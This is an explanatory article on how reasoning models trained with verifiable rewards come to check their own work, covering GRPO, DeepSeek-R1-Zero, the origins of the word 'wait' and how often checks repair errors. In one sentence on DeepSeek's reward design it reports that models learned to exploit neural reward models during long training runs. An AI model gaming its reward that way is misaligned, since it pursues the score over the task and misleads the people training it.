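# Learned self-verification in reasoning models trained on verifiable rewards

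## What is self-verification, and what are verifiable rewards?

Self-verification is when a language model checks whether its own step or answer is correct. It is easiest to see in reasoning models, which write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before answering, often at great length. Partway through a trace, the model may stop at a result, question it and go over the step again. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) quotes a typical opening of such a passage from OLMo-3, a model whose developers released every stage of its training: "Wait, is that correct?" Words such as "wait" and "hmm" that open such passages are called revision markers.

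Many reasoning models gained much of their skill from training that rewards a correct final answer regardless of the reasoning that led to it. It is therefore not obvious why they check their own work at all, or how useful those checks are.

### From base model to reasoning model

Developers first create a base model by training a network, initially with random parameters, to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) over trillions of tokens of text. The base model continues text fluently, but *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) points out that nothing in this stage teaches it to follow a user's instructions or to prefer good outputs to bad ones.

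Developers can turn a base model into a reasoning model by fine-tuning it on reasoning traces collected from another model or from people. This training gives every token in a trace the same weight, so the model learns to copy words like "wait" the same way it learns to copy algebra.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model learns from its own attempts. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name. Earlier reinforcement learning for chatbots relied on a reward model, a second neural network trained to predict which answers people prefer. RLVR replaces the reward model with a verifier, a procedure outside the model being trained that marks an answer right or wrong. For mathematics, the verifier can compare the final answer with an answer key, and for programming, it can run the code on a set of tests. Applying RLVR directly to a base model, without first fine-tuning it on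 worked solutions, is usually called zero-RL.

The rest of this section uses the equation 3(x − 4) = 2x + 1, whose solution is x = 13, as an example. A common mistake is to multiply only the x by 3, which gives 3x − 4 = 2x + 1 and the wrong answer x = 5. One round of RLVR on this problem goes as follows.

1. The training program gives the model the question and samples a group of complete responses. Sampling involves chance, so the traces differ. Some expand the bracket properly and others make the slip.
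2. The verifier extracts the final answer from each response and compares it with the key. A response ending in 13 earns a reward of 1, and any other earns 0.
3. The program converts each reward into an advantage, a number for how much better or worse the response did than the rest of its group.
4. The program adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens in above-average responses become more probable, and the tokens in below-average responses less so.
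5. The program moves on to new questions and samples from the updated model.

The model has no access to the answer key. The verifier's result affects the model only through changes to its parameters, and the verifier is no longer available after training ends.

### The GRPO advantage, worked through

Step 3 depends on the algorithm. Much of the work on reasoning models uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older standard, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network of similar size to predict how well a response will do, and uses that prediction as the baseline. GRPO drops the second network and uses the average reward of the group. If the rewards in a group have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of response i, whose reward is rᵢ, is

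$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Suppose the model tries the equation 16 times and gets the correct answer, 13, on four of those tries. The mean reward is 4/16 = 0.25. For rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct response then has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The 16 advantages sum to zero, apart from rounding.

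The advantages depend on how hard the question is. If only 1 response in 16 is right, it gets about +3.87 and the other fifteen get −0.26 each, so a rare success is weighted heavily. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias of the method, since dividing by a small standard deviation inflates the advantages on very easy and very hard questions. If all 16 responses are right, or all 16 are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question because every reward equals the mean.

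The full GRPO objective also includes a clipping rule, which limits how much a single update can increase the objective by changing a token's probability, and a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. Neither affects the explanation that follows.

### The same credit for every token

GRPO's update acts on individual tokens, but when only the outcome is rewarded, every token in a response gets the same advantage. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) proves this as a theorem. The only reward arrives at the end of the response, so the reward still to come is the same at every token. The advantage is that reward minus a baseline shared by the whole group, so it doesn't depend on the token's position either.

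For checking, the consequence is awkward. Imagine three of the 16 responses:

- The first expands the bracket correctly, reaches 13, writes "Wait, is that right? Yes, it is" without calculating anything, and answers 13. Every token gets +1.73, the idle question included.
- The second makes the slip and reaches 5. It then writes "Wait", puts 5 back into the equation, sees that the two sides disagree, redoes the expansion and answers 13. Every token gets +1.73, and so does the original slip.
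- The third also catches the slip by substitution, but makes a sign error in the repair and answers 11. Every token gets −0.58, including those of a perfectly good check.

So in any single update, a "wait" passage in an accepted response gains probability whether or not it helped. Over many samples, though, training can still favor useful checks over useless ones. If writing "wait" at a given point doesn't change the chance of a right answer, the increases and decreases in its probability cancel on average. The identity that Mishra and colleagues use to justify subtracting a baseline implies this. On average, only what raises the chance of acceptance gains probability. But real training uses groups of about 16 responses, so a habit that happens to accompany success can become more common for a while without contributing to it.

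Some methods assign credit more finely than plain GRPO with an outcome reward. *DeepSeekMath* also tries a variant in which a reward model scores each reasoning step. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey, describes VinePPO, which samples several continuations from an intermediate point and uses their average reward to estimate how promising that point was. In *Know When to Stop*, Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026) cut a trace wherever the model commits to an answer and credit each segment by whether the answer it leads to is right. They also reduce the credit for repeatedly confirming the same correct answer, arguing that full credit each time would encourage overthinking.

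### What DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reward measures

The best-known zero-RL model is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek trained it from its own base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, with 10,400 steps of GRPO. Each step used 16 sampled responses to each of 32 questions, for a total of 512. Accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, while the traces grew longer and the word "wait" became more frequent.

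The reward was the sum of two equally weighted parts, one for accuracy and one for format. The verifier determined the accuracy part, which for a mathematics problem was 1 if the final answer matched the reference and 0 otherwise. The format part encouraged the model to put its reasoning between a pair of tags, so that a program could separate it from the answer. If all 16 responses to a question got the format right, that part added the same amount to each reward and canceled out when GRPO subtracted the mean.

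Neither part scores the reasoning itself. A trace full of nonsense between the correct tags, followed by a correct answer, would earn the full reward. DeepSeek chose this design to leave the model free to find its own ways of reasoning. It also avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen models learn to exploit them in long training runs. Relying on automatic checks limits what the training can cover. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training questions because their correctness is hard to determine automatically.

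DeepSeek later built DeepSeek-R1 for general use. Unlike with R1-Zero, the company fine-tuned R1 on edited traces before its first round of reinforcement learning, and it preferred traces that contained reflection and verification. Checking in R1 is therefore weaker evidence about what rewards alone produce than checking in R1-Zero.

### Three things that "self-verification" can mean

Researchers use "self-verification" and its near-synonym "self-reflection" for at least three things: writing a revision marker, carrying out a check, and being able to tell right answers from wrong ones. Evidence about one often doesn't apply to the others. The earlier example of a model that made the slip and arrived at x = 5 illustrates the difference.

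Suppose the trace goes on, "Wait, let me re-check. Yes, x = 5." The model has written a marker without checking anything, but a method that counts words will still record this as reflection. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) uses such a method, with a list of terms like "wait", "recheck" and "reconsider". In the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, "wait" made up about 97.2% of the instances it found, so for that model the measure comes close to counting a single word. The method's advantage is that anyone can easily repeat the count.

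Suppose instead that the model puts 5 back into the equation. The left side is 3(5 − 4) = 3 and the right side is 2 × 5 + 1 = 11. This is a check, even without a marker. If the model then finds 13, the check was corrective, meaning that it turned a wrong answer into a right one. If the model had already reached 13, substitution would have given 27 on both sides, and the check would have been confirmatory, leaving the answer unchanged. A real check can also fail. The model might expand the bracket again, repeat the slip, and get 5 again, which would seem to confirm the wrong answer.

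In *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026) studied two small models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's traces. In one experiment, they set the probability of completing any word on a list of reflection markers to zero at every step of generation. The models could still verify and revise their work in other words. The effect on accuracy was mixed. With one sample per question, the larger model's accuracy rose from 38.7% to 41.5% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge and reasoning, but fell from 91.2% to 89.5% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

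Deciding what counts as a check is harder than counting words. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) gives a language model a strict rule for labeling steps. A step counts as reflection only if the reasoning model explicitly refers to its own reasoning and monitors, evaluates or revises it. Plain calculation never qualifies. The rule keeps ordinary algebra out of the count, but because it still depends on wording, it would probably also exclude the most useful check in the example, substituting 5 into the equation, if the model did so without comment.

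A single trace can't show whether a model can tell right answers from wrong ones, so this ability has to be measured over many cases. One could show the model a solution ending in 5 and another ending in 13, ask whether each is correct, and repeat this over hundreds of problems. *LUMOS* (2026) does this with multiple-choice questions and sorts the results into a table with four cells: right answers judged right, right answers judged wrong, wrong answers judged right, and wrong answers judged wrong. All four are needed because overall accuracy can hide missed errors. If 80 of 100 answers are right, a model that approves everything judges 80% of them correctly but catches none of the 20 errors. *FABSVer* (2026) cites several studies in which models trained with RLVR did tend to judge their own wrong solutions correct.

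Ordinary RLVR never rewards this judgment directly, but *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) explains how to train for it. The model receives a question and a candidate solution it generated itself, then judges whether the solution is correct. The verifier compares that verdict with the solution's known status. In the equation example, a model shown x = 5 would earn the reward by writing "incorrect", without having to find the correct answer, 13.

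A model can also be good at solving problems while almost never writing the marker "wait". Kou and colleagues tested Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with zero-RL. It scored 91.4% on MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems. Its base model scored 10.8% with the same prompt, though that prompt suits the base model badly. Open-Reasoner-Zero wrote "wait" four times in almost 2.4 million tokens of output.

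### Outside feedback and intrinsic self-correction

Judging an answer and repairing it are separate tasks, and repair depends heavily on what information the model is given. A model told that its answer x = 5 is wrong can start looking for the error, whereas a model asked only to review that answer must first determine whether anything needs changing.

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) called the second situation intrinsic self-correction: the model tries to repair its answer using only its own capabilities, with no outside information that an error exists. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) lists sources of outside feedback: code executors, proof assistants, search engines, human comments, stronger models and the correct answers.

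Correct answers are the most likely item on that list to mislead, because they can enter an experiment unnoticed. Huang and colleagues found that some earlier reports of successful self-correction had used the answer key, rather than the model's own judgment, to decide when to stop. The model revised its answer while it was wrong, and the experimenters stopped the process as soon as it was right. This prevents the model from changing a right answer to a wrong one, so accuracy can only stay level or rise. On a multiple-choice question, telling the model to try again also rules out an option.

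In RLVR, the verifier provides external feedback only during training, and it scores each response only after the response is complete. When the trained model later writes "wait" in the middle of a problem, without tools or external feedback, any correction it makes is intrinsic.

A model that rejects x = 5 applies some standard of correctness, and only the verifier's standard had consequences during its training. Is the standard it applies now its own, so that it can discover the error itself, or does its check imitate an external verifier that is no longer there? The philosopher Mark Bickhard calls an error that a system can itself discover "system-detectable error".

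## Where does the checking behavior come from?

The idea that rewards alone can teach a model to check its work rests mainly on DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek never rewarded the model for checking, yet it came to reconsider its earlier steps often in its reasoning traces. Later researchers found that base models already do some of this before any reinforcement learning.

### What changed while DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained

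*DeepSeek-R1* prints part of a trace from an intermediate version of the model and calls it an "aha moment". The problem is to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a > 1. The model squares both sides twice and gets x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0. It then writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and starts again from the original equation. DeepSeek took this as a sign that the model had learned to rethink.

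The famous excerpt shows only that the model wrote a marker and went over its work again. The printed lines contain no error or repair, since the quartic is correct and the restart begins with the same squaring step. DeepSeek left out the lines that would show whether the second pass helped.

Word counts over the whole training run are better evidence. DeepSeek merged three people's suggestions into a list of ten reflective words: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". As the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose, its use of these words grew to five to seven times the rate at the start of training. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

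However, as Kou and colleagues note, DeepSeek didn't adjust these counts for the amount of text, and the traces were getting much longer. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared R1-Zero with its base model on 500 questions from MATH, a set of competition problems. The average correct response grew eightfold, from 621 to 4,965 characters. If the traces that DeepSeek counted grew by a similar factor, the ten words became no more common per line of text. "But" and "however" would turn up more often in any longer text. The rise in "wait" is harder to explain by length, because the word hardly appeared at first.

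The timing of the spike in "wait" may be due as much to a higher output limit as to a new stage in the model's development. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum output from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and it reports that accuracy and response length both jumped as a result. Before the change, a trace with several restarts could hit the limit before reaching an answer and earn no accuracy reward, whereas afterwards it had room to finish. A second run with a constant limit would separate the two explanations.

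### Creation, amplification and selection

There are three main ways to read results like these. Reinforcement learning may create checking in a model that didn't do it before. It may amplify checking that the base model already does occasionally. Or it may select among the base model's habits, keeping those that lead to accepted answers and dropping the rest. Selection and amplification are compatible, since a habit that survives selection usually becomes more common. But unlike amplification alone, selection also predicts that some habits will shrink or disappear. Most of the disagreement is about whether reinforcement learning creates checking.

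It is hard to test whether reinforcement learning created a behavior, because a language model gives every possible token some probability, so the base model could in principle produce any passage. A more useful test is whether the behavior is common enough in the base model for training to find it. R1-Zero's training sampled about 5.3 million responses, so a behavior that occurs in one response out of 10,000 would have appeared about 530 times, even if its rate never rose. But a researcher who sampled 1,000 responses from the base model would have a 90% chance of never seeing it, and might conclude that reinforcement learning had created it.

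DeepSeek's explanation is closer to selection. Its base model was trained on ordinary web pages and e-books, including a lot of mathematics and code, which the company says exposed it to "a significant volume of reasoning trace data". The base model could therefore generate plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could select the good ones. DeepSeek also noticed that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, although it hadn't added synthetic text on purpose. So even R1-Zero, which wasn't fine-tuned on reasoning traces, may have started from a base model trained on other models' output.

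### Reflection before any reinforcement learning

The most direct test is to look for checking in R1-Zero's own base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. Earlier skeptics had looked at other base models, so Liu and colleagues gave this one 500 MATH questions in R1-Zero's prompt format. In one response, about Pascal's triangle, the model broke off with "*awkward silence* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." It then gave a correct formula for the number of entries in the first n rows. In another, it found that an equation gave no valid solution and proposed rechecking the problem's conditions.

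The study combined two methods to count such passages. One searched for 15 phrases, such as "recheck", "double-check" and "think again", but not "wait", which produced too many false positives. The other used GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, to judge whether a response showed self-reflection. Each method made mistakes that the other could catch. The phrase search flagged "increase k and check again", which was only an instruction in a trial-and-error search, and GPT-4o-mini flagged a response that simply stepped down through the multiples of 4. A question counted if at least one of eight responses to it showed self-reflection.

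By this measure, nearly all the base models Liu and colleagues tested, including DeepSeek-V3-Base and models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama families, already reflected. The wording differed by family. Llama models often wrote "think again", while DeepSeek models never wrote "re-evaluate" or "verify again", which were common in Qwen2.5. Liu and colleagues suspect that differences in the pretraining text caused this.

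These results count against the strong form of the creation hypothesis, at least for reflective language. They fit the amplification hypothesis well, because R1-Zero used reflective language more often than its base model did. But requiring only one reflective response out of eight is a lenient criterion, and a reflective phrase doesn't guarantee a competent check.

Liu and colleagues also doubt that longer traces indicate more checking. The usual form of GRPO divides each response's contribution to the update by its length. Suppose two wrong responses both have an advantage of −0.58, but one is 500 tokens long and the other 2,000. Each token of the short one contributes −0.58/500, or about −0.0012, and each token of the long one contributes a quarter of that. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, so wrong answers can grow longer without containing more checking.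 When Liu and colleagues removed the division by length (along with the division by the standard deviation), wrong responses stopped getting steadily longer.

It is less clear how much this bias affected R1-Zero. Its wrong responses were about 1.65 times as long as its right ones, but the base model's ratio was nearly the same, at 1.67. Right and wrong responses both grew about eightfold during training.

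### An experiment with four habits

If checking is present before reinforcement learning, it may help explain why some base models gain more from the training than others. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy et al., 2025) compared two small base models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models began with similarly low scores. After 250 steps of identical PPO training, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

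Gandhi and colleagues looked for four habits in the models' output, using GPT-4o-mini to label them:

- verification, or checking an intermediate result;
- backtracking, or giving up an approach that isn't working;
- subgoal setting, or splitting the problem into steps;
- backward chaining, or working back from the target.

Before training, the Qwen model showed more of all four behaviors than the Llama model of the same size, and more than Llama-3.1-70B, which is over 20 times as large. As Qwen's accuracy rose during training, it verified and backtracked more. The smaller Llama model did little of either throughout.

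This is only a correlation, and the two models differ in many other ways. So the researchers changed Llama's habits before reinforcement learning. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, write sets of Countdown solutions that showed particular habits. One set showed all four habits, one showed only backtracking, and three combined backtracking with one other habit. In each run, they briefly fine-tuned Llama on one of these sets, which they call priming, and then ran the same reinforcement learning as before.

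When primed with backtracking, Llama improved about as much as Qwen had, and in some versions more. Two control experiments tested whether the extra text alone could explain this. One used priming examples with no reasoning, and the other used meaningless placeholder tokens, matched in length to the set with all four habits. In both, Llama ended at about 30–35%, roughly where it had finished without priming. Priming with empty reasoning also harmed Qwen, which stopped using the habits it had started with.

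In another version, every solution in the priming set was wrong, and Llama did just as well as when the solutions were correct. It therefore can't have benefited from learning right answers. It seems to have learned a way of working through problems, which training on the reward then made effective.

The experiment also provides some of the best evidence for selection. When the researchers primed a model with all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened verification and backtracking and weakened subgoal setting and backward chaining. But when they primed it with only backtracking and one of the two weakened habits, that habit survived. Whether training keeps a habit apparently depends on which other habits the model has.

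Habits learned from Countdown examples might be useful only in Countdown, so Gandhi and colleagues also tried to instill them through more general text. They examined 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical web pages and found that verification and backtracking were rare even there, since published mathematics usually leaves out the false starts. DeepSeek similarly notes that human-written solutions often omit reflection and verification. Gandhi and colleagues then built two training sets of 8.3 million tokens each, one from documents rich in the four habits and one from documents with almost none, and rewrote both into the same question-and-answer format. Llama went on to match Qwen at Countdown when trained on the first set, but improved little when trained on the second.

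That second set matters because extra mathematical pretraining can help by itself. Liu and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-3B such pretraining without selecting text for particular habits. After reinforcement learning, it averaged 14.8% on five mathematics benchmarks with one collection of text and 20.7% with another, compared with 6.8% for the original model.

Gandhi and colleagues conclude that these habits cause models to improve, and for Countdown the evidence is good. But checking is unusually easy in Countdown because the question includes the target, so the model only has to do the arithmetic and compare. Most mathematics problems don't include anything to compare the answer with, and a model may need a harder kind of check to get the same benefit.

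### The history of "wait"

Kou and colleagues asked the narrower question of where the word "wait" comes from. They sampled solutions to MATH-500 problems from models at different stages of training and counted how often the word appeared per 1,000 tokens. They treated the word as absent if the rate was below 0.05. The table gives some of their results.

| Model | Training between the two counts | "Wait" before | "Wait" after |
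|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Zero-RL | under 0.01 | 0 |
| General-Reasoner, from Qwen3-4B-Base | Zero-RL | under 0.01 | 0.29 |
| OLMo-3 7B | Mid-training | 0.04 | 4.03 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Fine-tuning on traces | under 0.01 | 3.25 |
| OLMo-3 7B RL-Zero | Zero-RL | 5.07 | 12.68 |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | Zero-RL | 4.95 | 6.62 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B Think | RL after fine-tuning | 4.52 | 4.23 |
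| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, taught to write "wait" | RL after fine-tuning | 7.52 | 0 |

Researchers examined 18 zero-RL runs that started from base models that didn't use the word "wait". The runs used nine base models from the Qwen2.5, Mistral and Qwen3 families, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but "wait" stayed absent in 17 of the 18 runs, and similar words didn't take its place. In the researchers' own runs on Qwen2.5-Math, almost all the sentences that began with a word from their list of revision markers began with "however".

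The exception is General-Reasoner, trained from Qwen3-4B-Base. The base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens. After training, the rate was 0.29 per 1,000 tokens, mostly in self-corrections such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here. Let's re-examine." Kou and colleagues suspect that the behavior was latent in the base model, because Qwen3's pretraining included a stage rich in reasoning and synthetic data. It isn't known whether that data contained reasoning traces. The researchers' own GRPO run from Qwen3-4B-Base produced a rate of only 0.03, so General-Reasoner's training must have mattered too. But the same recipe applied to the larger Qwen3-14B-Base gave only 0.04.

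Where "wait" did become common, it usually came from training data. The clearest evidence is from OLMo-3, whose training stages are openly released. The word's rate never exceeded about 0.04 during pretraining, but reached 4.03 after mid-training, a shorter stage on more carefully chosen text that included reasoning traces. By then, 88.6% of the occurrences opened a sentence. The increase can therefore be traced to mid-training, but not to particular documents.

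Fine-tuning on traces had a similar effect. Of 14 models that started from a base model that didn't use the word, 13 wrote it at least 0.5 times per 1,000 tokens afterwards. The exception, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, began sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead, which also looks like imitation, but of traces in a different style.

Several of the 13 models were trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, and DeepSeek partly chose the style of that output. People rewrote some of R1-Zero's traces in a conversational first-person voice, and a language model used these as examples to rewrite more. DeepSeek warns that R1's vivid reasoning patterns "primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics". When a smaller model trained on R1's traces writes "wait", it may be repeating a style that people at DeepSeek chose.

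None of this contradicts the rise DeepSeek reported. R1-Zero's base model already wrote "wait" at times, as Liu and colleagues' examples show, and it was about 20 times the size of the largest model in the 18 runs. Kou and colleagues' own runs also lasted only 400 steps, compared with R1-Zero's 10,400. Their results do rule out a general rule that successful zero-RL makes a model write "wait".

Base models suitable for repeating the test are also becoming harder to find. All four Qwen3.5 base models that Kou and colleagues tested already wrote the word, at rates of 0.93 to 1.96.

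### When training multiplies the word, and when it erases it

If a model already uses "wait", reinforcement learning can greatly change how it uses the word. In OLMo-3's zero-RL run, the rate rose from about 5 to a peak of 17 at step 1,900 and ended above 12. It grew even more on GSM8K's easy word problems, from 4.62 to 17.10. On one MATH-500 problem that the model solved throughout training, "wait" appeared 10 times in the base model's solution and 36 times in the final model's, although the two solutions were broadly similar in length. By the end, the model also used "wait" simply to restate values that were already correct, as in "Wait, 2 is 2/1."

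The size of the increase depends on the sampling settings. With less randomness, the final model wrote "wait" 76.5 times per 1,000 tokens, compared with 5.1 for the base model, and 29.1% of its responses hit the length limit. Some of the increase is probably repetition.

The training recipe also matters. Kou and colleagues trained the same OLMo-3 base model with their own version of GRPO, which omits the penalty for drifting from a reference copy. After 400 steps, the rate was 0.81 times that of the base model, compared with 1.58 times at the same point in the original run. Restoring a small penalty gave an inconclusive result, so it isn't clear which difference between the recipes was responsible. In the OLMo models, reinforcement learning after fine-tuning on traces changed the rate only slightly.

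In one experiment, Kou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which doesn't normally write "wait", on 512 correct solutions whose sentences began with the word. The model then wrote it 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of GRPO, it didn't write the word once in over three million tokens, while its accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%.

Training favored shorter responses in general, because almost half of the fine-tuned model's responses had run into the 3,072-token limit and earned no reward. But this doesn't seem to explain why "Wait," disappeared, since it also disappeared when the researchers raised the limit to 8,192 tokens and counted only finished responses. When they inserted "Next," in place of "Wait,", training removed about seven-eighths of those too.

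The result fits selection better than simple amplification. If a word has no effect on the outcome, its probability should stay the same on average, so such a complete disappearance suggests that "wait", or the style of response it belonged to, reduced the chance of success. The planted "wait" was also a poor proxy for a real habit of checking, because it was interchangeable with "Next," and little checking probably depended on it.

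### Checking without the word

A model can check its work without writing "wait", so finding where the word comes from doesn't show where checking comes from. Kou and colleagues say that they measured the word, not the behavior. Their 17 runs are strong evidence that large gains in accuracy don't require "wait", but they don't show whether those models checked their work in other ways, or whether training made them do so more often.

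Gandhi and colleagues saw Qwen stop describing its checks as it trained on Countdown. Early in training, it would comment on a failed attempt, as in "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later, it tried combinations without comment until it found one that worked. It still had to compare each result with the target in some way to stop at the right place, so a count of verbal checks would have fallen even though the model was still checking.

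Counting actual revisions is laborious and error-prone. Kou and colleagues had a panel of people label which of 60 sentences from the OLMo-3 base model and the last checkpoint of its zero-RL run revised earlier work. Weighted to represent the full output, the share of revisions rose from 1.3% in the base model to 15.9% in the final checkpoint. Labels from one language model used as a judge instead showed a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%, while another model's labels roughly matched the panel's. The sample is small, but it suggests that training amplified revision as well as the word "wait". In a separate test with planted errors, "wait" also became more closely associated with mistakes, although it appeared more often after correct steps too.

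The judges' disagreement is a reason for caution about other studies, since Liu and colleagues and Gandhi and colleagues both relied on GPT-4o-mini to recognize reflection. It matters less for the priming experiment, which mainly compares scores in the game, because those scores don't depend on how anyone defines checking.

### Reports from a trillion parameters

The models in Kou and colleagues' zero-RL runs had at most 32 billion parameters, and checking might emerge differently in much larger ones. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applied zero-RL to a base model with a trillion parameters, 63 billion of them active per token, and to a related model with 104 billion. The first stage of training brought the larger model to 89.1% on AIME 2024, while the smaller one stayed below 72% even after more steps.

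Tang and colleagues report that the larger model began to verify its own work without being rewarded for it. The smaller model had needed a reward designed to encourage self-verification and a clear structure. Of the evidence here, this looks most like a case of training creating the behavior once the model was large enough.

One of their sample traces contains a real check but no revision marker in the steps they print. The problem asks for a moment generating function, a formula that summarizes a probability distribution. Any such function must equal 1 when its variables are 0, because probabilities add up to 1. The model derives a formula, substitutes zeros and confirms that the result is 1. It then compares the formula with known distributions as a further test.

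Reinforcement learning may not have created the checking behavior, for several reasons. Tang and colleagues say they filled mid-training, which came before any reinforcement learning, with difficult examples of models carrying out complex tasks. If those examples included checks, the larger model, like OLMo-3, already had checks to learn from. The first stage of training was also designed to favor long responses, which leave more room for checking. The larger model also seems to have inherited its slang. It wrote, "Wait, but I might have a brain fart here", phrasing that Tang and colleagues tentatively trace to internet forums in the pretraining text.

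One study tried to measure whether reinforcement learning extends what a model can do, using pass@1024, the chance that at least one of 1,024 attempts at a problem is correct. Pass@1024 rose early in training and then leveled off, while accuracy on a single attempt kept climbing. The study calls the early phase "discovery" and the later one "sharpening".

But a rise in pass@1024 doesn't require a new ability. Suppose the base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts. Its pass@1024 is then 1 − 0.9999¹⁰²⁴, or about 10%. If training raises the success rate to one in 1,000, pass@1024 becomes about 64%. That would look like discovery, although training only made the model more likely to solve a problem it could already solve. Tang and colleagues describe this phase as unlocking abilities that lay dormant after pretraining, and say that reinforcement learning can't go beyond what pretraining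 supplied. To show that training created checking in the stricter sense, someone would have to look for it in millions of the base model's responses, a search about as thorough as training itself.

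## Do the checks find and fix errors?

Most unprompted checks by reasoning models leave the answer unchanged. This holds for models of very different sizes, at least in competition mathematics, where most of the measurements come from. But because most first answers are right, even a useful checker would confirm far more answers than it corrected. A better measure of the checks is the share of wrong answers they repair and how much computation those repairs take.

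### After the first answer

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studied what eight reasoning models do after they reach an answer. The smallest model has 7 billion parameters and the largest, an updated DeepSeek-R1, has 685 billion. Four were trained with reinforcement learning, and the researchers class the other four as distilled, meaning trained on the output of a stronger model. Each model produced 3,427 traces on five sets of competition problems.

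A long trace often contains several candidate answers. On the equation 3(x − 4) = 2x + 1, a model might reach 13, substitute it and write 13 again, then solve the equation another way and write 13 a third time. Kang and colleagues used a language model to find every line that stated a candidate and a rule-based verifier to mark each one right or wrong. Human reviewers accepted 94% of the 426 extracted candidates they checked. The text between one candidate and the next counts as a reflection, so the example trace has two, and both go from a right answer to a right answer.

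Over 90% of the reflections repeated the model's earlier answer, which was sometimes wrong. In most cases, fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. The rest replaced one wrong answer with another or changed a right answer to a wrong one.

The researchers also found that final answers were between 1.4 and 3.5 percentage points more accurate than first candidates, depending on the model. The text after the first candidate made up between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens.

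### How many errors get repaired

The 2% figure is a share of all reflections, including those that followed a right answer and had nothing to correct, so it is not the share of errors that were fixed. Suppose a model attempts 100 problems, gets 80 right at first and reflects three times on each. If it corrects 4 of the 20 wrong answers, it has fixed 20% of its errors, but only 4 of its 300 reflections, or 1.3%, are corrective.

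Those invented numbers are close to the real ones for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. In a separate experiment, Kang and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognize candidate answers and used it to stop Qwen3-8B at the first one. The last column of the table is calculated from the two accuracies, and it is a net figure because some reflections may turn right answers into wrong ones.

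| Problem set | Accuracy, stopped at first answer | Accuracy, full trace | Tokens saved by stopping | Errors removed by continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 82.1% | 28.7% | 19% |
| AIME 2025 | 65.0% | 70.8% | 23.2% | 17% |
| AMC | 90.0% | 93.0% | 36.5% | 30% |
| MATH-500 | 94.4% | 97.4% | 49.4% | 54% |
| Olympiad Bench | 76.9% | 80.2% | 28.4% | 14% |
| Average | 80.9% | 84.7% | 29.9% | 20% |

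On MATH-500, stopping early more than doubled the error rate, from 2.6% to 5.6%. On the harder sets, continuing removed a much smaller share of the errors, perhaps because a model that fails a hard problem once is likely to fail it again. The classifier probably stopped some traces at lines that only looked like answers, which would make continuing seem more useful than it was.

The repairs take many tokens. Full traces averaged 15,125 tokens and traces stopped at the first candidate answer averaged 10,601, so the model used about 4,500 extra tokens per problem to gain 3.8 right answers per 100 problems. That is roughly 119,000 tokens for each additional right answer, about nine times as many as the model used per right answer when it stopped at its first candidate. The extra tokens would not be worthwhile for homework help but might be for an engineering calculation.

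### What reflective training data teaches

Models do better when trained on traces full of reflections, which is odd if reflections add so little. Kang and colleagues tested the effect of reflection by controlling how much of it a model saw in training. They took correct traces that stated the right answer more than six times and cut each one after its first, second, and so on up to its sixth candidate answer. The model that had written the trace then finished it from each cut. The six resulting training sets contained different amounts of reflection but had 28 million tokens each.

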